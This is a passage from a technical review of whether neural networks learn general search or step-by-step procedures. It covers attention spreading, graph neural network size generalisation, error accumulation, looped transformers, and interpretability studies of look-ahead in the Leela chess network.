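Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention must spread out as the input grows in any transformer that applies softmax to its whole input and has a finite vocabulary. The gap between the highest and lowest attention scores in such a transformer cannot exceed some limit δ. With n items in the input, no item's weight can therefore exceed e^δ/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

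How soon this matters depends on the gap. The researchers ran two Gemma language models on about 4,000 tokens of code and found average gaps of 5.7 and 5.8 across attention heads, so g = 5 is realistic. But the largest gap in the smaller model was 14.8, enough for a head to put over 99% of its weight on one item out of 10,000.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. The sets used in training had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16 items, 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. A search that relied on this kind of step might therefore work on somewhat larger problems but fail on much larger ones.

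Sharpening the attention after training raised accuracy at 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%, even when the scores were rescaled according to how spread out the attention was. Part of the failure is in the scores themselves. In large sets the wrong item sometimes scores highest, so giving all the weight to the highest-scoring item would not solve the problem either.

The recurrent layers of the Sokoban network avoid this problem because they use small filters instead of softmax attention. Path merging, the algorithm Saparov and colleagues found, is more vulnerable to it because each vertex has to copy the set held at one particular other vertex, and a larger graph has more vertices that could interfere.

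A long record of earlier items can cause errors too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that language models asked to spot repeated codes increasingly mistook new codes for old ones late in a run, possibly because the earlier codes interfered. A search that made this mistake with its list of visited places would skip places it had never explored.

### Local patterns that change with size

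In each round of a graph neural network's computation, every vertex updates its activations using those of its neighbours. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) defines a vertex's d-pattern as exactly what the vertex can learn in d rounds. The 0-pattern is the vertex's label. The 1-pattern adds the number of neighbours with each label, the 2-pattern adds those neighbours' 1-patterns, and so on. If all vertices have the same label, the 1-pattern is simply the number of neighbours.

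In some kinds of graph, these patterns change with size. Suppose each pair of vertices has a 10% chance of being joined by an edge. A vertex then has about 5 neighbours in a graph of 50 vertices and about 10 in a graph of 100. A network trained on the smaller graphs may never have processed a vertex with 10 neighbours.

Yehudai and colleagues proved that training on small graphs can leave a network's answers on large graphs undetermined. For example, one network might count edges by adding up the number of neighbours of every vertex and halving the total, which works for any graph. Another might do the same but use the wrong number for any vertex with more than N neighbours. If the training graphs contain no such vertices, both networks get a perfect training score.

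The proof shows only that bad solutions exist, but in Yehudai and colleagues' experiments, training tended to produce them when large graphs contained unfamiliar patterns. This happened even when the same network could have worked at every size with different weights. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) identifies the cause as a change in local structure, not a lack of capacity. A tester can check for this cause by adding vertices while keeping the number of neighbours per vertex about the same.

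A square in a grid maze never has more than four neighbours, however large the maze. The maze network of Bansal and colleagues extrapolates well to larger mazes, but Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues found in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2026) that it is less reliable under other changes. It solved only 72% of 9×9 mazes when the start could have several neighbours, which never happened in training, and its accuracy also fell sharply on mazes with loops.

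### Small errors over long runs

If each step is right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the run, then a run of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, 90% of 10-step runs succeed but only 37% of 100-step runs do. A network with a nearly perfect step rule can therefore still fail most problems ten times longer than those it was trained on. Small improvements in the rule also make a large difference. At 99% accuracy, half of all runs last about 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9%, half last about 693.

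In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions on language models, using a task that requires no planning. The model is given a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. It then receives one word per turn and adds that word's number to a running total. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs, partly because its accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

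To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. With a fully correct record, models with over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the worse they did. The researchers call this effect, in which one mistake makes another more likely, self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

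Long runs can also succeed more often than the formula predicts when errors are not independent. Suppose a network is 100% accurate per step on half of its problems and 98% accurate on the other half. Its average accuracy is 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step runs instead of the predicted 37%, because all the errors fall on the harder problems. Some search errors are also harmless because they affect branches that don't matter for the answer.

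The ability to correct mistakes changes the arithmetic even more. Suppose a correct state goes wrong with a probability of 1% at each step, and a wrong state has a 50% chance of being repaired at each step. Over a long run, the probability of being in a correct state settles at

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01) ≈ 98%

Even with a 5% chance of repair, it settles at 83%. A maze network that recalculates each square's distance using its neighbours' distances could correct itself this way if it still has access to the original maze. Correction is much harder if the network keeps only the latest result and overwrites everything needed to recalculate it.

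### A step rule that works beyond training and then fails

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines how such errors arise inside looped transformers. In its main task, the network receives a starting entity and a list of relations, each of which maps every entity to an entity. The network has to apply the relations in order and output the final entity. This is sequential composition, not search, because the input fixes every step and leaves no alternatives to compare. But a search also has to apply a rule repeatedly to a changing state, so it could fail for the same reasons.

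The network that Liang and colleagues analysed in most detail has three layers and no positional encoding. It runs one loop for the starting entity and one for each relation, so longer inputs get more loops. They trained it on inputs with up to 11 relations, giving it feedback only on the final answer. It was right on all test inputs with 11 relations, 70.3% of those with 19, and 1.6% of those with 29.

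The network keeps the current entity at the position where it will give its answer. In each loop, attention selects the next relation, and the network applies that relation to the entity. Two kinds of state swap support this account:

- Liang and colleagues replaced the activations at the answer position with those from another example. The network then applied its own next relation to the other example's entity, in 100% of cases at the fifth relation, 93.8% at the 11th and 95.2% at the 14th, which is beyond the training range.
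- They replaced a relation's activations with those of the same relation from an earlier or later loop. This made the network repeat the previous relation or skip the next one. Within the training range, both worked every time. At the 14th relation, repeating worked in 91.5% of cases and skipping in 93.1%.

The second experiment suggests that a relation's activations carry a signal for whether the network has already used that relation. Liang and colleagues estimated this signal from the 5th to 11th relations, as the average difference between a relation's activations when it is due and two loops later. They then replaced the 14th relation's activations with its later ones. The network treated the relation as already used, and accuracy on that step fell to 9.4%. Adding the estimated signal restored accuracy to 93.8%, the same as without intervention, while a random change of the same size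 left accuracy at 9.4%. The network therefore reuses the signal at positions that did not occur in training.

The signal's strength stays near 28 up to the 15th relation, then falls to 16.1 at the 21st and 9.1 at the 23rd. The activations holding the current entity also degrade on longer inputs. The researchers compared 64 inputs of 29 relations with copies that stopped after 19. Both versions require the same first 19 steps, but the network got 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right on the long versions and 84.0% on the short ones.

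They then copied the activations at the answer position from the short run into the long run, just before the step being tested. Accuracy on steps 12 to 19 rose to 83.6%. The extra relations were still in the input, so their number alone cannot explain most of the failure at these steps. The rule still worked when given a good state, which the long run no longer produced.

The network also rarely recovered from a mistake. In a separate sample, 21 of the 64 runs with 19 relations and all 64 runs with 29 had an error early enough to leave time for recovery. None of these runs returned to the correct sequence of entities and stayed on it.

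Liang and colleagues calculate the chance of a run without errors as

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₖ)

where each h is the chance of an error at that step, given that all the earlier steps were right. This formula doesn't assume independence. If h rises with depth, as their measurements suggest, success falls faster than it would with a constant error rate.

In a second looped network, intermediate results stayed correct and readable after the network could no longer build on them, which could mislead a researcher using probes. The network stores each new entity at the position of the relation that produced it. Five loops after the network computed an entity, the activations still identified it correctly 96.9% of the time. But when the researchers moved such activations to a later position, the average probability of the correct next entity peaked at 0.04, compared with 0.65 for fresh activations.

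### Exact states as a repair

A neural network's activations can drift away from the states it was trained on, whereas each correct step of a conventional algorithm leads to a state the algorithm can handle. To prevent this drift, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, forced every vertex and edge into one of a fixed set of states after each step. They also used hard attention, which selects a single item, and kept quantities such as path lengths outside these states, where the network could change them only by simple operations such as copying and adding.

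The researchers trained this network on graphs of up to 16 vertices. It scored perfectly on six graph problems, including breadth-first search and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, on test graphs of up to 1,600 vertices. Because there were so few possible states, the researchers could also prove that the learned procedures are correct on graphs of any size.

This success depended on help from the algorithm, which supplied the correct state after each step during training and always set the number of steps. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks for breadth-first search without the intermediate states, none reached a perfect validation score. Their results show that a network can avoid drift and spreading attention, but not that ordinary training will teach it to.

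*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* helps show which parts of such a repair matter. Recurrent transformers had to compute every value in a network of linked arithmetic operations. They trained on problems with up to 32 values, with feedback on each step, and were tested on problems with up to 128. With continuous states, accuracy declined slowly as the problems grew. Converting the state to discrete symbols after each loop helped considerably.

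The best version also learned to correct mistakes, because the researchers randomly corrupted some of its intermediate values during training. It was nearly perfect at every size tested. It needed more layers in each loop, probably because it had to repair old values before computing new ones.

Training a network to predict exact states may not be enough if nothing forces its activations to stay exact. In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) trained transformers on sequences of one to four paper folds and tested them on five to eight. Some of the networks also had to predict the exact state of the paper after each fold. With absolute position codes, this extra training raised accuracy on the longer sequences only from 2.1% to 2.6%. Rotary codes alone raised accuracy to 65.1%, and adding state prediction brought it to 66.7%. Most of the improvement came from the position codes, although the abstract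 emphasizes state prediction much more than these results justify. No version did well on larger sheets of paper.

Language models can keep an exact state by writing it down. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. Combining several attempts at each elementary step made the steps more reliable. If single attempts are 99% accurate and their errors are independent, all 196 steps succeed 14% of the time. Taking the majority of three attempts at each step raises this to 94%.

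### Scoring one step from a correct state

In an ordinary extrapolation test, spreading attention, unfamiliar local patterns and accumulated errors all lead to a wrong answer on a large problem. To distinguish them, a tester can put the network into a correct intermediate state from that problem, let it take one step and check the result, then repeat this with states from different parts of the solution.

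If a model writes out its steps, this only requires editing the text, as Sinha and colleagues did when they corrected the record. If the model searches internally, the tester can copy activations from a run that reached the same state successfully, as Liang and colleagues did with their shorter inputs. The copied state must include all the open candidates and their scores, not just the current best candidate.

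| One step from a correct state | Likely explanation for failure on large problems |
| --- | --- |
| Right on small and large problems | Errors build up, or the state degrades during the run |
| Right on small problems, wrong on large ones | The step rule fails on the new states |
| Wrong even on small problems that the network normally solves | The test is faulty, so it explains nothing yet |

In the last case, copying may have damaged the state, or the tester may have misunderstood the network's procedure. This can easily happen. In the networks of Liang and colleagues, activations may contain the right entity in a form that the next step can't use. A correct step from a copied state is therefore stronger evidence than a wrong one.

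Single-step accuracy can also be used to predict the success rate of whole runs. If each step is 99% accurate from a correct state, about 37% of 100-step runs should succeed. An observed rate of 35% would fit occasional errors adding up, while a rate of 2% would suggest that the state gets worse during the run or that errors make further errors more likely.

If single steps fail on large problems, the tester can add irrelevant candidates while leaving the local structure unchanged. A drop in accuracy would suggest that attention is the cause. To test for unfamiliar local patterns, the tester can change the number of branches at each junction while keeping the number of candidates fixed. The tester can also run both tests on problems no longer than those in training, where errors have few steps in which to build up.

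### Whether a rule that fails on new states was ever a rule

One could argue that a step rule that works only on familiar states is a collection of memorized responses rather than a rule. This is hard to settle from test scores because the two edge-counting networks give identical answers on every graph like those in training.

A process can count as search and still fail on larger instances. A network that compares ten candidates and picks the best is searching, even if its attention could not distinguish between a thousand, whereas a network that has only memorized a move for each local pattern is not searching at any size.

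Evidence that the network reuses its parts can help tell these cases apart. In the main network of Liang and colleagues, a signal estimated from the 5th to 11th relations also worked at the 14th and 17th, and the network could apply a late relation to an entity from another example. Separate memorized responses for each position would not explain these results, so the network seems to have learned a rule that works over a limited range.

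Successful extrapolation does not prove that a network has learned a step-by-step rule either. On some arithmetic tasks, Liang and colleagues' networks solved longer problems correctly even though many of the intermediate values were hard to read from their activations. Different intermediate values can lead to the same final answer in these tasks, so a network may not need to track them exactly.

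Knutson and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a network has learned an algorithm only if its procedure is correct, interpretable and able to scale to harder problems. Their recurrent maze solver came close to an algorithm called dead-end filling, which blocks off dead ends until only the route remains. Its output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including mazes with loops that dead-end filling gets wrong. But it also failed on some mazes where the start had several neighbours, which dead-end filling would have solved. They conclude that the network learned the algorithm only approximately. Even if it had learned the algorithm exactly, it would not be searching in the strict sense, because dead-end filling removes squares without comparing routes.

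More varied training data did not produce a more general rule. When Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on data that included mazes with loops, these networks were much better at such mazes than the earlier ones but worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. Their outputs were also harder to match to any known algorithm.

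## Search results distilled into a one-pass chess policy

The chess network Leela learned from the results of a tree search, whereas the maze networks of Knutson and colleagues had to find a procedure for themselves. Training one system to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. Leela's policy network reproduces the search's preferences in a single forward pass, without running the search, and plays very well. It may have learned to look ahead, or it may have stored many of the search's conclusions as patterns. The two behavioural tests cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers have looked inside the network and at the kinds of position it gets right.

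### How the network learns from the search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, whose training method Leela follows. For any position, AlphaZero's network outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

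To choose a move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The search repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position to the edge of the tree it has built so far, where the network evaluates the position. It favours moves that have a high p, have led to good positions, and have been visited less often. The share of visits each available move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays both sides of each training game this way until the game ends with a result z.

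Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss moves the predicted value towards the game's actual result. The second, a cross-entropy, moves the network's move probabilities towards those produced by the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides the search in later games, and that search supplies better training targets.

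Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search visits them 40, 340 and 20 times. The targets are then 10%, 85% and 5%. The cross-entropy starts at 1.17 and reaches its minimum of 0.52 when the network matches the targets. The search may have visited the second move most often because it wins a queen four moves later, but the policy target contains only the three moves' shares of the visits, so the network can produce the 85% by any method that works.

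The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network, but its target was much the same. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) that this target does not quite suit a player without search. Visit counts are only a rough guide to which move such a player should choose. The training games also come from a player that searches, so they contain different positions from those the network would reach alone.

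### How strong the network is without the search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared several chess players with and without search. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about 91%. The puzzles are 10,000 positions from the chess website Lichess, and a player has to find the whole winning sequence.

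| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 search simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

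Only the policy rows show play from a single pass. In the value rows, a program tries every legal move, about 30 in an average position, and uses the network to evaluate each result. This is a search one move deep, run outside the network.

The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues also runs once for each legal move. It learned from 15.3 billion estimates of how likely a given move was to win, all produced by Stockfish, a chess engine that uses conventional search. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. That rating is not directly comparable with the tournament rating of 2299 because the two come from different groups of players. Miłosz and colleagues prefer to call such networks master level, not grandmaster level, because nobody has tested them in slow games.

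Newer versions of Leela are somewhat stronger. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture that added over 100 Elo points to the full engine. Miłosz and colleagues rated the policy of one such network at 2374 and found that it solved 93.9% of 100,000 puzzles. They then trained it further on games it played without search, which raised its puzzle score by about one percentage point and its rating by 12 to 17 points, depending on the version. Another copy, trained only on puzzles, solved 96.8% of them but lost 258 Elo points, so a network's puzzle score is a poor measure of how well it plays.

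### Why neither signature can decide

The first hypothesis is that the network has stored the outcomes of many searches as patterns. It may have learned, for example, that a certain knight move usually wins when the enemy king is in the corner and a rook can reach the edge of the board. The second hypothesis is that the network's layers work out where moves lead, at least in some positions, and use the result to choose a move.

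Success on unfamiliar boards does not rule out pattern recognition, because a new position can contain a familiar arrangement of a few pieces. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions that Ruoss and colleagues used also appeared in their training data, which rules out memory of whole boards but not recognition of these smaller patterns.

A tester cannot give Leela more computation within a pass. Its 15 layers each run once, as in any standard transformer, and its input is fixed at 64 squares, with no way to add filler tokens. Running it again on the same board gives the same answer, as with the Sokoban ResNets.

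Adding an external search with 400 simulations raises Leela's rating by 566 points over its policy alone, enough to score about 96% against it. But this tests the whole engine, in which ordinary code builds the tree and picks the most visited move, so the gain doesn't show whether the network itself looks ahead. The search would help a network that only recognizes patterns by letting it apply them to later positions, and it would also help a network that looks ahead by going further than its layers can.

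Training deeper networks does not show whether they look ahead, either. Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers with different numbers of layers, making the deeper ones narrower to keep the parameter count fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Accuracy may have stopped improving because training failed to extend an internal look-ahead, because the networks relied on patterns that need no more depth, or because the narrower layers offset any gain from depth. Each network was also trained separately, so the comparison cannot show how any one of them would perform with more computation.

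Extrapolation can't be tested on a larger board because parts of these networks only fit a board of 64 squares. Leela produces a 64×64 grid of scores, one for each pair of starting and landing squares, and part of its attention calculation processes all the squares together using weights made for exactly 64 of them. The newer architecture from Monroe and colleagues has a similar component that outputs one attention adjustment for every pair of squares.

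Harder positions on the standard board seem a reasonable substitute. Miłosz and colleagues measured how often the newer Leela network solved forced mates of different lengths. Their puzzles with mates in up to four moves came from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a study of a Leela network's internal computation. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move the network chose preserved the forced mate, so a mate in five required five correct choices.

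Dividing each score by the score for mates one move shorter gives a rough estimate of how often the network found the first move. This assumes that, after a correct first move, the rest of the puzzle is as hard as a typical shorter one.

| Mate in | Whole solution correct | Estimated first move correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
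| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

Accuracy still falls with depth after this correction. Look-ahead with a limited range would cause this decline, but so would relying on learned patterns, because a longer combination depends on more details and any specific long combination is rarer in training. The training games may also have contained many long mates, in which case these puzzles are no harder than the training data.

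A wrong answer is also ambiguous. In 71% of the puzzles this network failed, the correct move was its second choice. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela can also solve a puzzle in its middle layers and then lose the solution in later ones.

### Three lines of evidence for look-ahead

To find positions where look-ahead would matter, Jenner and colleagues filtered 900,000 Lichess puzzles using Leela, which has 109 million parameters, and a second chess network with 390,000. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%, while Leela gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line of play was fairly predictable. This left 22,500 puzzles.

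In Jenner and colleagues' main example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. They count each player's turn separately, so the rook move is the third move. They guessed that Leela stores information about a move at the square where the piece lands, because Leela's final score for a move depends only on the activations at its starting and landing squares.

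The first line of evidence comes from activation patching. The researchers made an altered copy of each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece, and kept only changes that cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10%. In the early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect. The third move's landing square became important in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square had the largest effect in the final layers.

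The second line of evidence is an attention head in layer 12 that carries this information from the third move's landing square back to the first's. In 29.8% of puzzles, the weight connecting those two squares was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. Setting it to zero did far more damage than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Out of 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 78 whose attention follows the way knights, bishops or rooks move. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked information from its landing square in the rook heads, leaving only the connection to the rook's starting square. They did the same for the other two pieces, using puzzles that continued beyond the third move. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5, enough to lower a probability of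 50% to 18%. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece or information from a random square had little effect.

The third line of evidence is a probe that starts from the square where the first move lands and predicts the square where the third move lands. It uses the same kind of calculation as the attention head in layer 12. The researchers trained it on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was highest after layer 12.

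The probe's main weakness is that it shows only a correlation, and the interventions make up for this. But concluding that the interventions concern future moves takes some interpretation, as Jenner told Filan in episode 38.3 of the podcast AXRP.

The selected puzzles are also unusual. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining 17%, where setting the single attention weight to zero had less effect than setting the rest of the head to zero. The selected puzzles make up only 2.5% of the original collection, and Jenner's impression was that the same mechanisms are much less common in random positions.

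Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the algorithm or test whether Leela compares several lines. In a post about the work, Jenner describes how a network could look ahead without comparing lines. It could follow one promising line and, if that line failed, fall back on a move that usually seems safe. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but the evidence was anecdotal.

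### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth. In most types of puzzle, patching the fifth move's landing square measurably affected the choice of the first move. For the seventh, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better than one trained on a randomly initialized network. Seven moves therefore seem close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

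Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. The fifth move mattered most when the third and fourth moves shared a square and the fifth went to a different one, as when a player sacrifices a piece and then attacks elsewhere. The fifth move hardly mattered when it landed where the opponent had just moved. The same ordering appeared for the third move and, less clearly, for the seventh. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from all three moves.

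The same mechanism seems to be reused at several distances, which is some evidence against a separate memory for each combination. But its strength depends on the pattern of squares, and the layer-12 head matters more for checkmates, while another head matters more for other tactics.

Cruz also tested alternative lines, using puzzles where Leela assigned a probability of at least 30% to each of two first moves. Both moves had to lead to predictable continuations, and one had to be the correct solution. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met all these conditions.

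Patching the third move's landing square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. So Leela uses information about later moves in both lines, which is closer to search in the strict sense than look-ahead along one line. However, the probabilities of all moves add up to 100%, so anything that lowers one move's probability raises the others. The experiment shows that each first move depends on its own continuation, but Leela may not compare the two moves before the final layer turns their scores into probabilities. The effects were also smaller than in the single-line puzzles, and the four groups that Cruz plotted contained only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

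Jenner described a similar but informal test to Filan. In a few positions with two ways to start a mating sequence, Leela's estimate of its winning chances stayed high when one was disrupted and dropped when both were. This is what one would expect if Leela had computed that either route was enough to win. Jenner and colleagues never developed the test into a systematic experiment.

Cruz acknowledges that none of these results can determine whether Leela truly plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

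### Patterns that span several moves

A critic had already raised this problem in the discussion of Jenner's post, arguing that Leela could have learned patterns that span several moves. In the main example, it could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. It would then learn exceptions, such as a black knight guarding h4 or a black bishop that can drop back to block the check.

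A network that only recognized patterns would also need information about h4 to determine whether its pattern applied. Patching h4 would change its choice, and a probe could be trained to place the rook there. But it would generalize less far than a network that followed the moves. If no training game had shown a bishop blocking this mate, the pattern recognizer would miss a defence that the other network would find.

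Jenner replied that the two descriptions lie on a spectrum. A network might recognize the block only for a rook on h4, for a rook anywhere on the h-file, for any rook, or for any piece giving mate. The more cases one mechanism handles, the more it resembles a general algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, on the grounds that the same attention heads work across a broad range of positions.

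The critic proposed separating the two accounts by training a network to predict both the best move and whether a forced mate exists, while leaving one tactical theme out of the mate-prediction examples. If the network looks ahead, it could play through the moves it already knows and still predict the mate. Jenner expected a narrow theme to carry over anyway if the two outputs shared most of their computation, so success on such a theme might not persuade a sceptic.

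### A test on composed puzzles

The critic later tested Leela on composed chess problems, which people invent to have surprising solutions and often look unlike positions from real games. Starting with 193,704 problems, the critic discarded those with unusual rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White is winning easily and only has to find the fastest mate, a task Leela never trained for. The critic therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

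Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, random choice would succeed about 3% of the time. The critic saw three signs that this success came from pattern recognition:

- If Leela calculated as far as the mate, longer mates should be harder. Overall, it found the first move more often in the longer ones.
- A player who has calculated a forced mate should be almost certain of winning. When Leela chose correctly, it put White's winning chances at about 40% on average, whatever the length of the mate. When it chose wrongly, it put them at about 30%.
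- Leela's estimate depended heavily on how many pieces each side had. When White was far enough behind, the average estimate fell to zero even in problems where Leela had found the winning move.

The first sign is weak because, as the critic's explanation suggests, composers of short problems have few moves to work with and so probably make the first one especially surprising. In the puzzles used by Miłosz and colleagues, longer mates were harder even after correcting for the number of moves, although this result is for a newer Leela network.

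The low estimates are harder to reconcile with look-ahead. If Leela looks only a few moves ahead, it could find a good first move in a mate in six without looking as far as the mate. But a mate in two takes only three moves as Jenner and colleagues count them, which is well within the range where they and Cruz found look-ahead. Leela's estimates should therefore have been much higher for these problems than for the longer ones, but they were not.

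One possible explanation is that the policy uses information that the value output ignores, since training fits the two outputs to different targets. Jenner's informal test with two routes to mate makes this less plausible as a general explanation, because the value output did respond to the possible mates.

Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often chose the right first move without computing the follow-up that made it work. If natural-looking moves were often correct by luck, Leela's confidence would hardly differ between right and wrong choices. Jenner and colleagues had tried to avoid this by discarding puzzles that a much smaller network could solve. The critic had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that it selected problems on which networks do badly.

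This reply explains the small gap between 40% and 30%, but it also means admitting that Leela often fails to see the win in these problems. The test is as close to an extrapolation test as the standard board allows, because the positions are so unlike those in training. Its result suggests that any look-ahead Leela has does not carry over reliably to such positions. We can infer much less from it about tactical positions from ordinary games, where Jenner and colleagues found their evidence.

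The critic conceded that the results also fit a mixture, in which Leela relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead occasionally helps, but still held that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of Leela's success. Jenner thought that went too far, but agreed that look-ahead might contribute only a small part of Leela's playing strength.

### When the missing signature is a true negative

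Whether Leela's missing signatures are false negatives depends on which account is right, and on whether the tester is asking about search or about look-ahead:

| What Leela does | As a test for look-ahead | As a test for search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizes stored patterns only | True negative | True negative |
| Looks ahead along one line | False negative | True negative |
| Evaluates several lines and selects one | False negative | False negative |

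If Leela only recognizes patterns, a tester who concludes from the missing signatures that it does not search is right by luck, because the signatures would also be missing under the other two accounts. More passes on the same board would still have changed nothing, and the network still could not have accepted a larger board.

Evidence from Leela's internals makes the first row unlikely for the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected. Cruz's experiment somewhat supports the third row, although patterns that each cover a whole line could produce the same result. For composed problems, the first row may well be correct, since Leela's estimates show little sign that it detects even the short mates. The same missing signature can therefore be a false negative for the selected puzzles and a true negative for composed problems.

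## Correct moves overridden in the last layers

Both behavioural tests score only a network's final output. If a network finds the right move and a later layer replaces it, the tests record the same failure as if the network had never found it. Sandmann and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) found thousands of chess positions where this happens in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had shown to look ahead.

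### Reading a move from every layer

The logit lens, which applies a network's output head to an earlier layer, is simple to use when each layer only adds its results to a running total. Leela also rescales the total after each layer's attention step and again after its feed-forward step. Its output head was trained on activations that had gone through all of these rescalings.

Sandmann and colleagues read the network's move choice after a given layer by setting the outputs of all later attention and feed-forward steps to zero while keeping the rescaling. The output head then turned the activations at the 64 squares into move probabilities. Their version of the lens adds no trained parts. Some other versions train a decoder to reproduce the final output, which would tend to erase the disagreements between earlier layers and the final output that they wanted to study.

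The layers are numbered from 0 to 14. In a tournament between the readouts, the rating rose from 609 after layer 0 to 993 after layer 5, then only to 1117 by layer 11. It reached 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. Until about layer 12, a readout's ranking of the moves had little in common with the final ranking.

In one puzzle that Leela solves, the top move changes several times between layers. The solution, a knight sacrifice that leads to mate, is the top move after layer 6, with a probability of 27%. A losing queen check is ahead after layers 9 and 10, and a rook move after layer 12. The sacrifice then rises to 49% after layer 13 and 88% in the final output.

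### Solved midway and lost at the output

Leela's final output solved 88.6% of 10,000 ordinary Lichess puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if an earlier layer solved it but the final output did not. Their figures imply about 450 forgotten puzzles, roughly 40% of the failures.

To study them in detail, the researchers built a larger set from about 900,000 puzzles, with filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. The correct first move also had to be Leela's top choice after some intermediate layer but not in the final output, and Leela had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% when given the position before it. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved.

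In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player at some point falls below the starting material balance. Most of the correct first moves are checks or captures, but in 68.3% of the puzzles Leela's final choice is a quiet move. The filters may favour sacrifices, so the ordinary puzzles allow a fairer comparison. Among those, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

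Counting a success after any layer gives many opportunities for an intermediate layer to rank the correct move first by chance. However, the correct move ranked first after layer 13 in 43.7% of the set and after the last layer's attention step in 63.4%. In most of these puzzles, then, the final feed-forward step moved it out of first place.

### Whether look-ahead still works in these puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' three experiments on the forgotten puzzles, starting with activation patching. Patching the landing square of the third move, the player's second, had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. The effect faded after layer 11, as the information moved to the first move's landing square. Solved puzzles have the same pattern. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, patching the third move's landing square did more damage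 than 95% of patches to a random square.

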